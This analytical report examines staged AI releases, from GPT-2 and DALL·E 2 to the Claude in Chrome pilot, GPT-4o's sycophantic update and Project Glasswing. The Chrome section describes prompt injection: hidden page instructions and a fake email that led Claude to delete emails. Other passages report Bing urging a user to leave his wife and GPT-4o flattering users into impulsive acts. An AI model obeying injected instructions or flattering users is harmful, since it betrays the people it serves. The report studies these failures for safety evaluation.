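OpenAI monitored websites and forums whose users had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone was writing code to do it, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted their interest, so the announcement may have drawn attention to the misuse it warned about. In November the company reported "no strong evidence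 of misuse so far".

There are at least three possible explanations:

- Staging worked. It kept the best versions away from misusers while researchers and the public prepared.
- GPT-2 was not dangerous enough. Spammers and propagandists may have found it easier to write their own text or reuse old text than to get reliable results from the model.
- People misused it where OpenAI could not see. They could run a downloaded copy on their own computers and had no reason to discuss it in public.

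OpenAI could not rule out the last of these through monitoring. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring revealed little about sophisticated criminals and governments, the groups with the most resources, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Misuse can go unnoticed even when a developer runs the model on its own servers. Spammers later used OpenAI's API for four months before a security firm alerted the company, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*.

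The main evidence against the first explanation is that others could build the model too. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to show that it could be done. Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest GPT-2.

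Skilled misusers therefore had alternatives for the last few months of the staged release. If OpenAI's restrictions had been the main obstacle, some misuse should have appeared by the autumn. That makes the second and third explanations more likely for skilled users, although a few months is a short time to build and run a disinformation campaign. Staging may still have delayed people who could not train or adapt a model themselves. Solaiman and colleagues expected staging to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills.

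To find out which explanation was right, researchers would have needed to measure how much machine-written text appeared on large platforms before and after each release. This would have been difficult with the detectors of 2019. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts, an increase in machine-written posts from 0.1% to 0.3% is hard to distinguish from an ordinary change in how people write.

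### Criticism at the time

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the threat from GPT-2. According to Wikipedia's *GPT-2* article, critics said there was no evidence that the model could pose the threats OpenAI described, and one called the decision to withhold it "malicious BS".

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published an open letter asking OpenAI to release the full GPT-2 model. The letter compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which makes it easy to fake a photograph but has done society little harm because everyone knows about it. If that is right, withholding a model delays the public awareness that protects people. OpenAI also wanted the public to learn what such models could do, but it could argue that the announcement and the smaller versions were enough for that.

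MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the fanfare around the release. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the company was creating historical examples, meaning precedents set early that developers could follow when the stakes were higher. For the same reason, OpenAI kept to its schedule in November even though others had by then released larger models. It called GPT-2 a "test case" for a full staged release.

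This defence holds even if GPT-2 was harmless, and the precedent had some influence. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington took a similar approach with Grover, which could write fake news as well as detect it. AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator about as large as the models already public. But rehearsing with a harmless model can also make people less likely to believe the next warning.

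OpenAI wanted better ways to weigh risks against benefits before publication. It also wanted closer contact between laboratories, because it had been unable to find out how far most attempts to copy GPT-2 had progressed. It thought each new partner increased the risk of a leak. It suggested that developers might vet researchers once and then give them access to several models, instead of negotiating a separate agreement each time.

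### GPT-3: approval for people and for apps

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. In June 2020 it opened a private beta that let approved developers use the model through an API. Applicants filled in a form about their background and why they wanted access, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*. Tens of thousands of people joined the waitlist, and OpenAI admitted them in batches and monitored their use of the model.

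By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. Despite its size, the beta was still private in that every user needed approval.

Before developers could offer an app to the public, they had to pass a second check, in which OpenAI reviewed what the app would do. The company also limited how much text each customer could generate and how quickly. It tried out less familiar uses with a few customers first, as it explained in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022).

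OpenAI had capped the length of each piece of text because past influence campaigns had relied on people writing long, misleading articles. In one of these trials, it studied longer texts with a few customers and found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be a greater risk.

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waitlist for its GPT-3 API. OpenAI (2021) said it could do this because its safeguards had improved. It now had models that followed instructions better and a free filter that developers could use to catch harmful text, and it could review apps and monitor for misuse. *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021) reported that new users could sign up with just an email address. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) added that they had to be in a supported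 country, which ruled out users in Cuba, Iran and Russia.

OpenAI continued to review apps and limit content. It banned hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. It banned adult content because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones, and said it might allow some uses once the system improved.

OpenAI had therefore stopped vetting people but was still vetting apps. That suited a text generator, because an app could spread harmful text to thousands of readers, while one person experimenting with the model could do much less harm. It would not suit today's cyber models, because a single user could attack a company without launching an app. Vetted-access programmes for these models check the applicant in detail.

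OpenAI's announcement gave no figures to support the decision, such as how many applicants or apps it had rejected, how often the filter missed harmful text, or how much misuse it had found.

### The misuse OpenAI had not expected

Some of that information came in March 2022. OpenAI had designed its rules and monitoring mainly to counter influence operations, which use misleading political content to sway the public, and malware written with Codex, its programming model. But it stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be rarer. It was slow to deal with some cases because it had no clear policy on them.

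This supports Gans's assumption that developers discover some harms only through use, since no laboratory test could have shown how many people would want to use GPT-3 to advertise fake cures.

The account does not show that the private beta revealed the problem. It covers almost two years, including three and a half months after the waitlist ended, and OpenAI did not say when it caught the misusers. If most of them arrived after November 2021, the company learned more from open access than from the beta. The word "hundreds" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many customers OpenAI checked or how many misusers it missed, and a careful influence operation may be harder to catch than a clumsy spammer.

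OpenAI's original worry was right in the long run. In February 2026 it reported banning accounts involved in influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). The same report covered romance scammers.

### DALL·E 2: from 200 users to open sign-up

DALL·E 2 makes images from written descriptions. In February 2022 OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers to look for its flaws, and one of their main suggestions was to restrict the first release to trusted users, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI did so. The table shows how access grew, based on a timeline from OpenAI (2022) and later figures from OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

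| Month (2022) | Who could use DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|
| April | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waitlist |
| July | One million people from the waitlist, invited over several weeks |
| September | Anyone who signed up; more than 1.5 million users making over 2 million images a day |
| November | More than 3 million users making over 4 million images a day; developers could build the model into their apps |

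The first users had close ties to OpenAI, so their behaviour was a poor guide to what a million strangers would do. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* puts the limit at 400 people, including 200 employees, ten creatives and 165 "company friends", such as board members and a few Microsoft employees.

*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) gave the first figures on misuse. By 18 May, users had made more than 3 million images. Of the images downloaded or shared publicly, fewer than 0.05% had been flagged as possible violations of OpenAI's rules. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, which works out to less than one confirmed violation per 6,600 images downloaded or shared. OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible for confirmed violations.

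The 0.05% covers only images that users downloaded or shared, though The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* described it as a share of all images generated and called the result very positive. OpenAI did not say how many images were neither downloaded nor shared, and the figure also omits any violations that nobody flagged. If the same rate had applied in September and users had downloaded or shared everything they made, there could have been up to 300 confirmed violations a day.

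OpenAI's treatment of faces shows how safeguards have to change as the group of users grows. During the preview, it asked users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. It thought this had been effective, and a small group of trusted people could reasonably be expected to comply. It lifted the restriction in June. By July, when it was about to invite a million people, it was instead using technical blocks that rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022).

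Users had also reported biased images. In July OpenAI began to adjust the results when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. This is hard to interpret without the starting figure, because an increase from 1% to 12% would leave most of the problem in place. OpenAI had already acknowledged the bias when only about 400 people had access, so the preview did not uncover it, but early users supplied examples that helped the company develop and test a fix.

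OpenAI also made its filters more accurate and removed the most explicit material from the training data. When it ended the waitlist, it said it had built new ways to detect and stop misuse (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). These improvements are more specific than those it reported for GPT-2 or GPT-3. But neither the July nor the September announcement gave a new rate of flagged images, so outsiders cannot tell how much the changes helped.

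### What none of the three releases could measure

In all three cases, OpenAI chose the early users, looked for misuse and decided what to publish. It disclosed some unflattering results, such as the extremist text and its wrong guesses about GPT-3. But it was selling access to GPT-3 and, from July 2022, to DALL·E 2, so it had a commercial reason to conclude that its safeguards were ready. No outside body checked its figures before it widened access.

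OpenAI also could not measure the effect of staging, because it did not know what would have happened if it had released the same model to everyone at once. It could have used the waitlist to test its filters, by randomly assigning each week's 1,000 new DALL·E 2 users to either the old or the new filters and comparing how often the two groups broke the rules. But that would not have shown whether keeping everyone else out had prevented any harm.

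Other developers' open releases make the results even harder to interpret. The Brown students published their copy of GPT-2 about three months before OpenAI released its largest version. EleutherAI, a research group that Leahy co-founded, published the weights of GPT-J, a much smaller model than GPT-3, in June 2021, while GPT-3 still had a waitlist. In June 2022, anyone could make images with a small imitation of DALL·E 2, according to Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022). Two months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a far more capable image generator.

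Someone OpenAI had refused or banned could switch to one of these models, and OpenAI would have no record of what they did with it. A low rate of violations on DALL·E 2 might therefore mean that its safeguards prevented harm, or only that the people most likely to cause harm were using other models.

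## Trial releases: what limited numbers of users revealed

From 2023 onwards, developers released whole products to limited numbers of users, including a chatbot in a search engine, an assistant that operates a web browser and an app for making videos. Some of these trials exposed a serious fault early enough for the developer to act on it, while others missed one or failed to contain it. The number of participants does little to explain the difference.

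### Bing chat: a fault in long conversations

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within about two weeks it had admitted more than a million people from a waitlist. After the first week, Microsoft reported that 71% of users' ratings of the chatbot's answers were thumbs up rather than thumbs down.

In a chat lasting about two hours, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke it into an unintended tone. The company had not fully expected people to use a search engine for long, personal conversations.

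On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions and each user to 50 questions a day. Only about 1% of conversations had run to 50 messages or more, so most people lost little. A few days later it raised the limits to six questions per conversation and 60 a day, and it kept raising them as it adjusted the system.

The preview exposed a fault that short internal tests could easily miss, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations ten days after the preview began. The limit kept people out of the conditions in which the model misbehaved while Microsoft worked on repairing it. Public complaints from users and journalists made the fault obvious. The ratings were little help because they were averaged over millions of short searches, which hid problems in a few long conversations.

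### Claude in Chrome: 1,000 users and a known danger

In August 2025 Anthropic began a trial of a browser extension, now called Claude in Chrome, that lets its model Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for a user. The company admitted 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of its paid plans, from a waitlist. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* asked for volunteers without safety-critical or sensitive systems. The company also blocked the extension from some risky kinds of site, including financial services.

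The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. The model reads the user's request and the web page together, so it may treat a command on the page as the user's. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude deleted emails after reading a fake message from the user's employer that said to delete them for "mailbox hygiene" and that no further confirmation was needed. Attackers can also hide instructions from the user by writing them in white text on a white background. The problem is worse in browsers because any page or advertisement may contain an attack, and a hijacked assistant can send messages or buy things from the user's accounts.

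Before the trial, Anthropic tested 123 attacks across 29 scenarios. The new safeguards cut the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific kinds of attack, such as form fields that people can't see, they cut it from 35.7% to zero. All these figures came from internal red teaming, not from the 1,000 users. Anthropic ran the tests in a mode in which Claude acts mostly without asking permission, so the figures probably overstate the risk to a user who checks each important step.

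Anthropic thought 11.2% was too high for a general release and said it wanted to get much closer to zero. The table shows its later results and names the model where Anthropic identified it.

| Published | Test | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment (Opus 4.5) | 8.0% | 7.6% with the original safeguards, 1.4% with the improved ones |
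| July 2026 | Professional red-teamers, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each (Opus 4.8) | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | The same (Opus 5) | 3.7% | 0% |

The tests differ too much to read the table as a single trend. The attacker in the November test combined techniques already known to work and adapted them as it went. The original safeguards did very little to stop it on Opus 4.5, although they had halved the success rate in August. On each of the four models Anthropic tested, roughly five times as many attacks succeeded with the original safeguards as with the improved ones. This is the best available evidence that keeping the first version small avoided harm.

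Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to every paid plan on 18 December. It had planned to use the 1,000 users' experience to improve its classifiers, but it is unclear how much they contributed. In November, Anthropic attributed its progress to training on simulated web pages, better classifiers and expert red teaming, and it did not report how many attacks the users had encountered or how many had succeeded.

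The trial's users may have encountered very few malicious instructions, because attackers have little reason to plant them for an assistant that only 1,000 people use. Attackers have more reason to do so as the product spreads, so a quiet trial would have been weak evidence of safety. Limiting access may also have shifted some of the risk to other products. People on the waitlist could have used other companies' browser assistants, which were already appearing, or Anthropic's older feature for controlling a computer, which had done worse than the extension in the August tests.

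Persistent attackers remained a problem after the wider release. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that when the security firm Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with very strong attacks, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Success rates also depended on the setting. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on.

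By July 2026 Anthropic had a stronger set of safeguards, called auto mode. One part checks what the model is about to read and another checks what it is about to do, so an attack has to get past both. With auto mode on, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5, where 29.7% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none did with auto mode. A highly capable model can therefore still be easy to hijack without such safeguards, and users depend heavily on them.

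The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the result a big deal, while noting that OpenAI had admitted the problem might never be fully solved. With zero successes in 1,290 attempts, the 95% upper bound from the theory section is about 2.3% for a new scenario, because the ten attempts on each scenario are not independent. If all the attempts were independent, the bound would be about 0.23%. In September Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it published, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

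As the measured risk fell, Anthropic relaxed some of the original restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude now asks permission to open financial sites, which the pilot had blocked. In the main version of the side panel, Claude screens its own actions by default and pauses only when an action seems to need approval. The company still warns that the risk is "not zero".

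Total harm can rise even when the attack success rate falls, if more people are exposed. If 1,000 people each face one attack and 11.2% succeed, there are 112 victims. If a million people each face one and 0.08% succeed, there are 800.

Tests of the model also don't cover the software around it. Outside researchers have found flaws in the extension's own code, according to The Hacker News (2026) and CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*. They reported one flaw, which Anthropic has since patched, nine days after the company opened the extension to all paid plans. When the pilot began, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed". The later results make his view look too pessimistic about the model's resistance to hidden instructions, though they can't rule out attacks that nobody has tried.

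### GPT-4o: the users liked the fault

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it finished the rollout the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was overly agreeable, or sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

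OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several checks that the update had passed. Staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and safety tests focused mostly on malicious users. Experts also spent time talking to the model. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product. OpenAI has not said how many people took part.

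The model did well in automated tests, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said it "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not added a test for it to the launch process. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the experts' vague unease, which Willison considers the biggest mistake in the affair.

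OpenAI's A/B test missed the model's sycophancy because people often enjoy agreement and praise, which raised the scores. Testing with more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The detection formula holds only if someone recognises a fault when it occurs, and many of these users gave the sycophantic answers a thumbs up.

The training made this worse because OpenAI had added users' thumbs ratings to the signals that reward the model. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Because the model had been trained partly to earn the same kind of ratings that OpenAI then used to evaluate it, those ratings weren't an independent check.

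Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that, of every 100 users, 60 slightly prefer the new version, 38 don't care, and two are in distress and receive encouragement to do something reckless. The new version would win the comparison easily. Some of the harm may also take weeks to develop. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

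Other changes may have contributed. OpenAI had tested many of them separately and found each one beneficial, but their combined effect was different. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin said the update also launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. By then all users had been exposed. If OpenAI had held the rollout at 1% of weekly users over the weekend, about five million people would have had the new version, which would probably have been enough to produce the same complaints with a hundredth of the exposure.

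OpenAI then changed how it approves launches. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy and said it would give more weight to experts' impressions and announce even small updates. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers would comment on a model before launch. A volunteer can explain that a model is too eager to agree, which a thumbs rating can't convey. But people who volunteer may be unusually fond of the product, and those most at risk from flattery may not notice it.

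### Sora 2: invitations that spread

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025 with an iPhone app for people in the United States and Canada. Users needed an invitation, and each new user could invite four others. Bill Peebles, head of the Sora team, said people downloaded the app a million times in less than five days.

Invitations that users can pass on are a weak limit on access. If 1,000 people each invite four others, and everyone invited does the same, the fifth round alone brings in more than a million people. OpenAI could slow this growth by issuing fewer codes, but it was not choosing who joined, whereas it had chosen the first users of DALL·E 2.

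The bigger difficulty was that a video can harm people who never use the app. Limiting invitations reduced the number of people making videos, but anyone who saw one might still be deceived or upset by it. Users copied their videos to other social networks, where anyone could watch them, and tools for removing Sora's visible watermark appeared within days. Some videos showed copyrighted characters, and others put dead public figures in degrading scenes.

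OpenAI changed the rules while the app was still invite-only. At first it expected copyright owners to opt out if they did not want their characters used. On 3 October Sam Altman promised them more control, closer to an opt-in system. On 16 October the company stopped users making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after complaints from his family. The early release revealed these problems, but mostly by letting them happen in public. OpenAI appears to have published no violation rate for this period, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new rules reduced violations.

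### Fable 5.2: fewer blocks, but how many attacks?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, it reported that the safeguards had blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing across its chat, programming and office products than they had with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic did not say how many people took part in the testing.

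When the safeguards block a request to Fable, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead, so each false alarm gives an honest user worse service. Early users are well placed to reveal these errors because they bring ordinary work that testers might not think of.

However, the number of blocks would also fall if the safeguards had become more lenient. Anthropic says they are as robust as before, but the figures from early testing can't confirm this because they don't separate wrongly blocked requests from dangerous ones. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know how often each version blocks harmless requests and how often it lets harmful ones through. The second rate has to come from red teaming, since early users will include few attackers.

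When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it set the model's cyber safeguards to block more than it thought necessary in the long run, while it worked on reducing false alarms. With this approach, early mistakes mostly inconvenience people, whereas they can do harm if a developer starts with lenient safeguards and tightens them after an incident.

### What made some trials more informative

A trial is more informative if the developer measures the harm it is worried about. Anthropic counted successful attacks, so an increase could only be bad. Microsoft and OpenAI collected ratings, which could stay high while a model did something alarming. Ratings are a reasonable way to find out whether people want a product, but a developer also needs to decide in advance what result would stop the launch, because otherwise it will be tempted to give the most weight to the most favorable results.

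Changing one thing at a time also makes it easier to identify what caused a result. The November 2025 test of Claude in Chrome used the same attacker and the same models with old and new safeguards, so the difference in results almost certainly came from the safeguards. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, and OpenAI could offer only an early assessment of which ones had caused the trouble.

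The developer then needs time to act on what it finds. Anthropic left three months between its first 1,000 users and the next stage, while OpenAI rolled out GPT-4o to every user in about a day. No measure could have helped much at that speed, because two days passed before the company understood the complaints.

Limiting the number of users works best when the harm falls on the users themselves. People in the Chrome pilot risked mainly their own emails and accounts, and had agreed to that risk. For a video generator, restricting what users could share would have contained more of the harm than restricting who could join. OpenAI could have kept early videos inside the app, for example, though determined users could still have recorded their screens.

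A larger trial could also measure how much harm the product causes outside the laboratory, which none of these developers reported. A developer with a long waitlist could admit people from it at random and compare them with those still waiting. The developer of a browser assistant, for example, could ask both groups about hijacked accounts, deleted emails and payments they had not approved. Such events would probably be too rare to show a difference among 1,000 users, but the waitlist for a popular product may contain hundreds of thousands of people.

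## Did early access help defenders? The evidence from Project Glasswing

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic used trial releases to find faults in their own products, but Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to find faults in other organisations' software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. By November there was enough public data to judge part of the result.

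### The plan and the steps it depended on

The partners agreed to use the model on their own software and on open-source code, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It promised to report publicly within 90 days and published its first results after about six weeks. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations followed on 2 June. In October, Anthropic moved existing members into the least restricted tier of its Cyber Verification Program.

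For the project to prevent an attack, six things have to happen:

1. The model finds a possible flaw.
2. Someone verifies that the flaw is real.
3. Someone reports it to the people who maintain the software.
4. They write a patch and release it.
5. Users install the patch.
6. An attacker who would otherwise have used the flaw can't.

A company searching its own code controls the first four steps. With open-source code, Anthropic can find and report a flaw but has to wait for the maintainers to fix it. Installing a patch prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. Nearly all the public evidence is about the first four steps.

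### An independent study of 13 firms

The most thorough independent evidence comes from Mosk (2026), a researcher at Queen Mary University of London. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* examines all 176,384 vulnerabilities published in the CVE system between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appear only in China's national database. A CVE record shows when a flaw became public and whose product it affects. Mosk used two catalogues to identify the flaws attackers had used, one from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and one from the security company VulnCheck.

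The study covers IBM and the twelve launch partners, which include Anthropic. Mosk compared these 13 firms mainly with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join the project. A smaller comparison used 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Some of these may have joined in June, so that comparison stops at the end of May.

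The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the growth in disclosures at the Glasswing firms and subtracts the growth at the comparison firms over the same period. In simplified form, Mosk's equation is:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

- N is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that became public in a month. Adding 1 makes it possible to include months with none.
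- The firm effect absorbs lasting differences, such as Microsoft always publishing far more than Lenovo.
- The month effect absorbs changes common to all firms.
- Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has joined, and 0 otherwise.
- β is the extra growth at firms with access.

In the main comparison, from October 2025 to September 2026, β is 0.784, so access multiplied disclosures by e^0.784, or about 2.2. The Glasswing firms had averaged 29 vulnerabilities each a month, so this is about 36 more per firm each month. The table gives Mosk's main estimates as percentages, with 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors.

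| Comparison | Extra disclosures | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | 119% | 46% to 228% |
| Chinese firms, allowing the Glasswing firms their own steady trend | 99% | 32% to 199% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for access to Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 3% to 158% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 40% | −5% to 107% |
| Chinese firms, pretending the launch was a year earlier | −3% | −21% to 18% |

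With only thirteen firms, ordinary standard errors can make a result look too certain, so Mosk also estimated the effect for each Glasswing firm separately and tested the average. The main result held up, with a p-value of 0.002, meaning that an average this large would arise by chance about twice in 1,000 times if access had no effect. It also did not depend on any single firm. Leaving out Google lowered the estimate most, but the rise was still about 100%.

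### Was it Mythos?

Anthropic picked its partners deliberately rather than at random. They include some of the world's largest software makers, which have big security teams and were likely to make good use of the model. The firm effects control for any constant advantage these companies had, but not for one that was about to grow. Mosk found no significant difference in trends between the groups in the months before the partners got the model, and no effect in a test with a false launch date. Both checks make it less likely that the partners were already pulling ahead, but they can't show what would have happened after April without Mythos.

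A bigger difficulty is that the Chinese firms could not use any of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. Comparing against Chinese firms therefore partly measures the value of American AI in general. When Mosk adjusted for Opus 4.6, the estimated effect of Mythos fell from 119% to 63%. That estimate still includes any effect of the public models released after the launch, which the adjustment cannot separate from the effect of Mythos.

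The 26 non-Chinese firms are a better comparison in this respect because they could use the same public models as the partners. But there are only two months of data after the launch, and some of the 26 may also have had Mythos, because Anthropic never named the 40 or so other organisations it admitted in April. Cloudflare, one of the 26, almost certainly had access, since Anthropic used its results in May as an example of what partners had found. Cloudflare publishes very few CVEs, so it alone would hardly change the result, but if other firms in the group also had access, the 40% figure is too low.

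The records of who found each flaw also cast doubt on how much of the rise came from early access. Internal teams at the average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws they had found themselves per month before access and 32 per month afterwards, as one would expect if Mythos was helping them. But this increase accounts for only about a third of the overall rise, or two fifths if flaws that a firm published without crediting anyone count as internal. Individual outside researchers, who did not get Mythos, also reported about three times as many flaws in these firms' products as before. Better public models are a likely reason for that increase, which would probably have happened without Glasswing.

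The figures vary widely by organization. Google's average rose from 70 a month before the launch to 671 between June and September, while the Linux Foundation's barely changed. Oracle's rose from 28 to 719, although it was not a launch partner. It may have joined later, but outsiders can't check.

Early access therefore probably led the partners to disclose more flaws, though the headline figure of 120% likely overstates what Mythos itself added. Companies can also choose whether to fix a flaw quietly or publish a record of it, and firms in a much-publicised project may have become more willing to publish.

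### Severity and speed of repair

Mosk found that the additional disclosures included serious flaws. High-impact vulnerabilities rose by about 150% relative to Chinese firms, more than vulnerabilities overall. Flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled, as did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who is allowed to do something. The last increase suggests that the firms were finding more than the simple memory errors that AI models detect most easily.

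The firms also weren't just publishing old flaws they had held back. An organisation reserves a CVE number when it accepts or confirms a report, and publishes the record later. At Glasswing firms, the median wait between the two steps fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change.

Mosk tested whether faster discovery had overwhelmed the people who write patches, using 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers, had reported to software makers. The Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix such flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Distributors of the Linux operating system also passed on fixes for flaws in these firms' software as quickly as before, with a median delay of one day.

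These tests include only flaws that someone fixed and published, so if a company had a thousand confirmed flaws waiting in a queue, they wouldn't appear in the data. Mosk accepts that there may be a bottleneck at this stage.

Glasswing also seems to have changed where some outside researchers looked for flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code later reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had never worked on it, though the 95% range runs from 7% to 80% and part of the fall may continue an earlier trend. They reported about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese companies. Outside reports to the Glasswing firms still rose overall because newcomers reported more than enough flaws to offset the fall. If the established researchers moved because the easy-to-find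 flaws were gone, software makers without Mythos benefited from it indirectly.

### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

When a vulnerability is published, attackers learn about it as well as users. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. Afterwards, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, with a 95% range of about 0.1 to 1.8. The share exploited within three months fell by less, and that fall was not statistically significant. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the fall was significant for the three-month share but not for the one-month share.

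The comparison with Chinese firms rests on very few cases, since attackers exploited only eight of those firms' vulnerabilities within three months of publication. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

Even if the decline in the share of flaws exploited is real, it need not mean fewer attacks. If a company publishes 100 flaws one year and 200 the next, and attackers exploit two each year, the share halves but no one is safer. The data roughly fit this pattern. Mosk found no significant change in the number of exploited flaws compared with the large non-Chinese firms. The estimate for exploitation within three months is a fall of about a third, but the range is from a 68% fall to a 38% rise.

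If defenders found more flaws first, the most direct sign would be fewer zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before public disclosure. The number of zero-days in the Glasswing firms' products did not change significantly either. The firms together averaged only about four a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year. Before the project began, attackers had also probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September.

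According to the paper's summary, frontier AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". That is accurate for the extra flaws, but attackers might never have found them. Mosk also assumes that attackers did not have Mythos, although there was some unauthorised use of it.

### What the partners report about their own code

Anthropic's figures are much larger than Mosk's. In May, the company said the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

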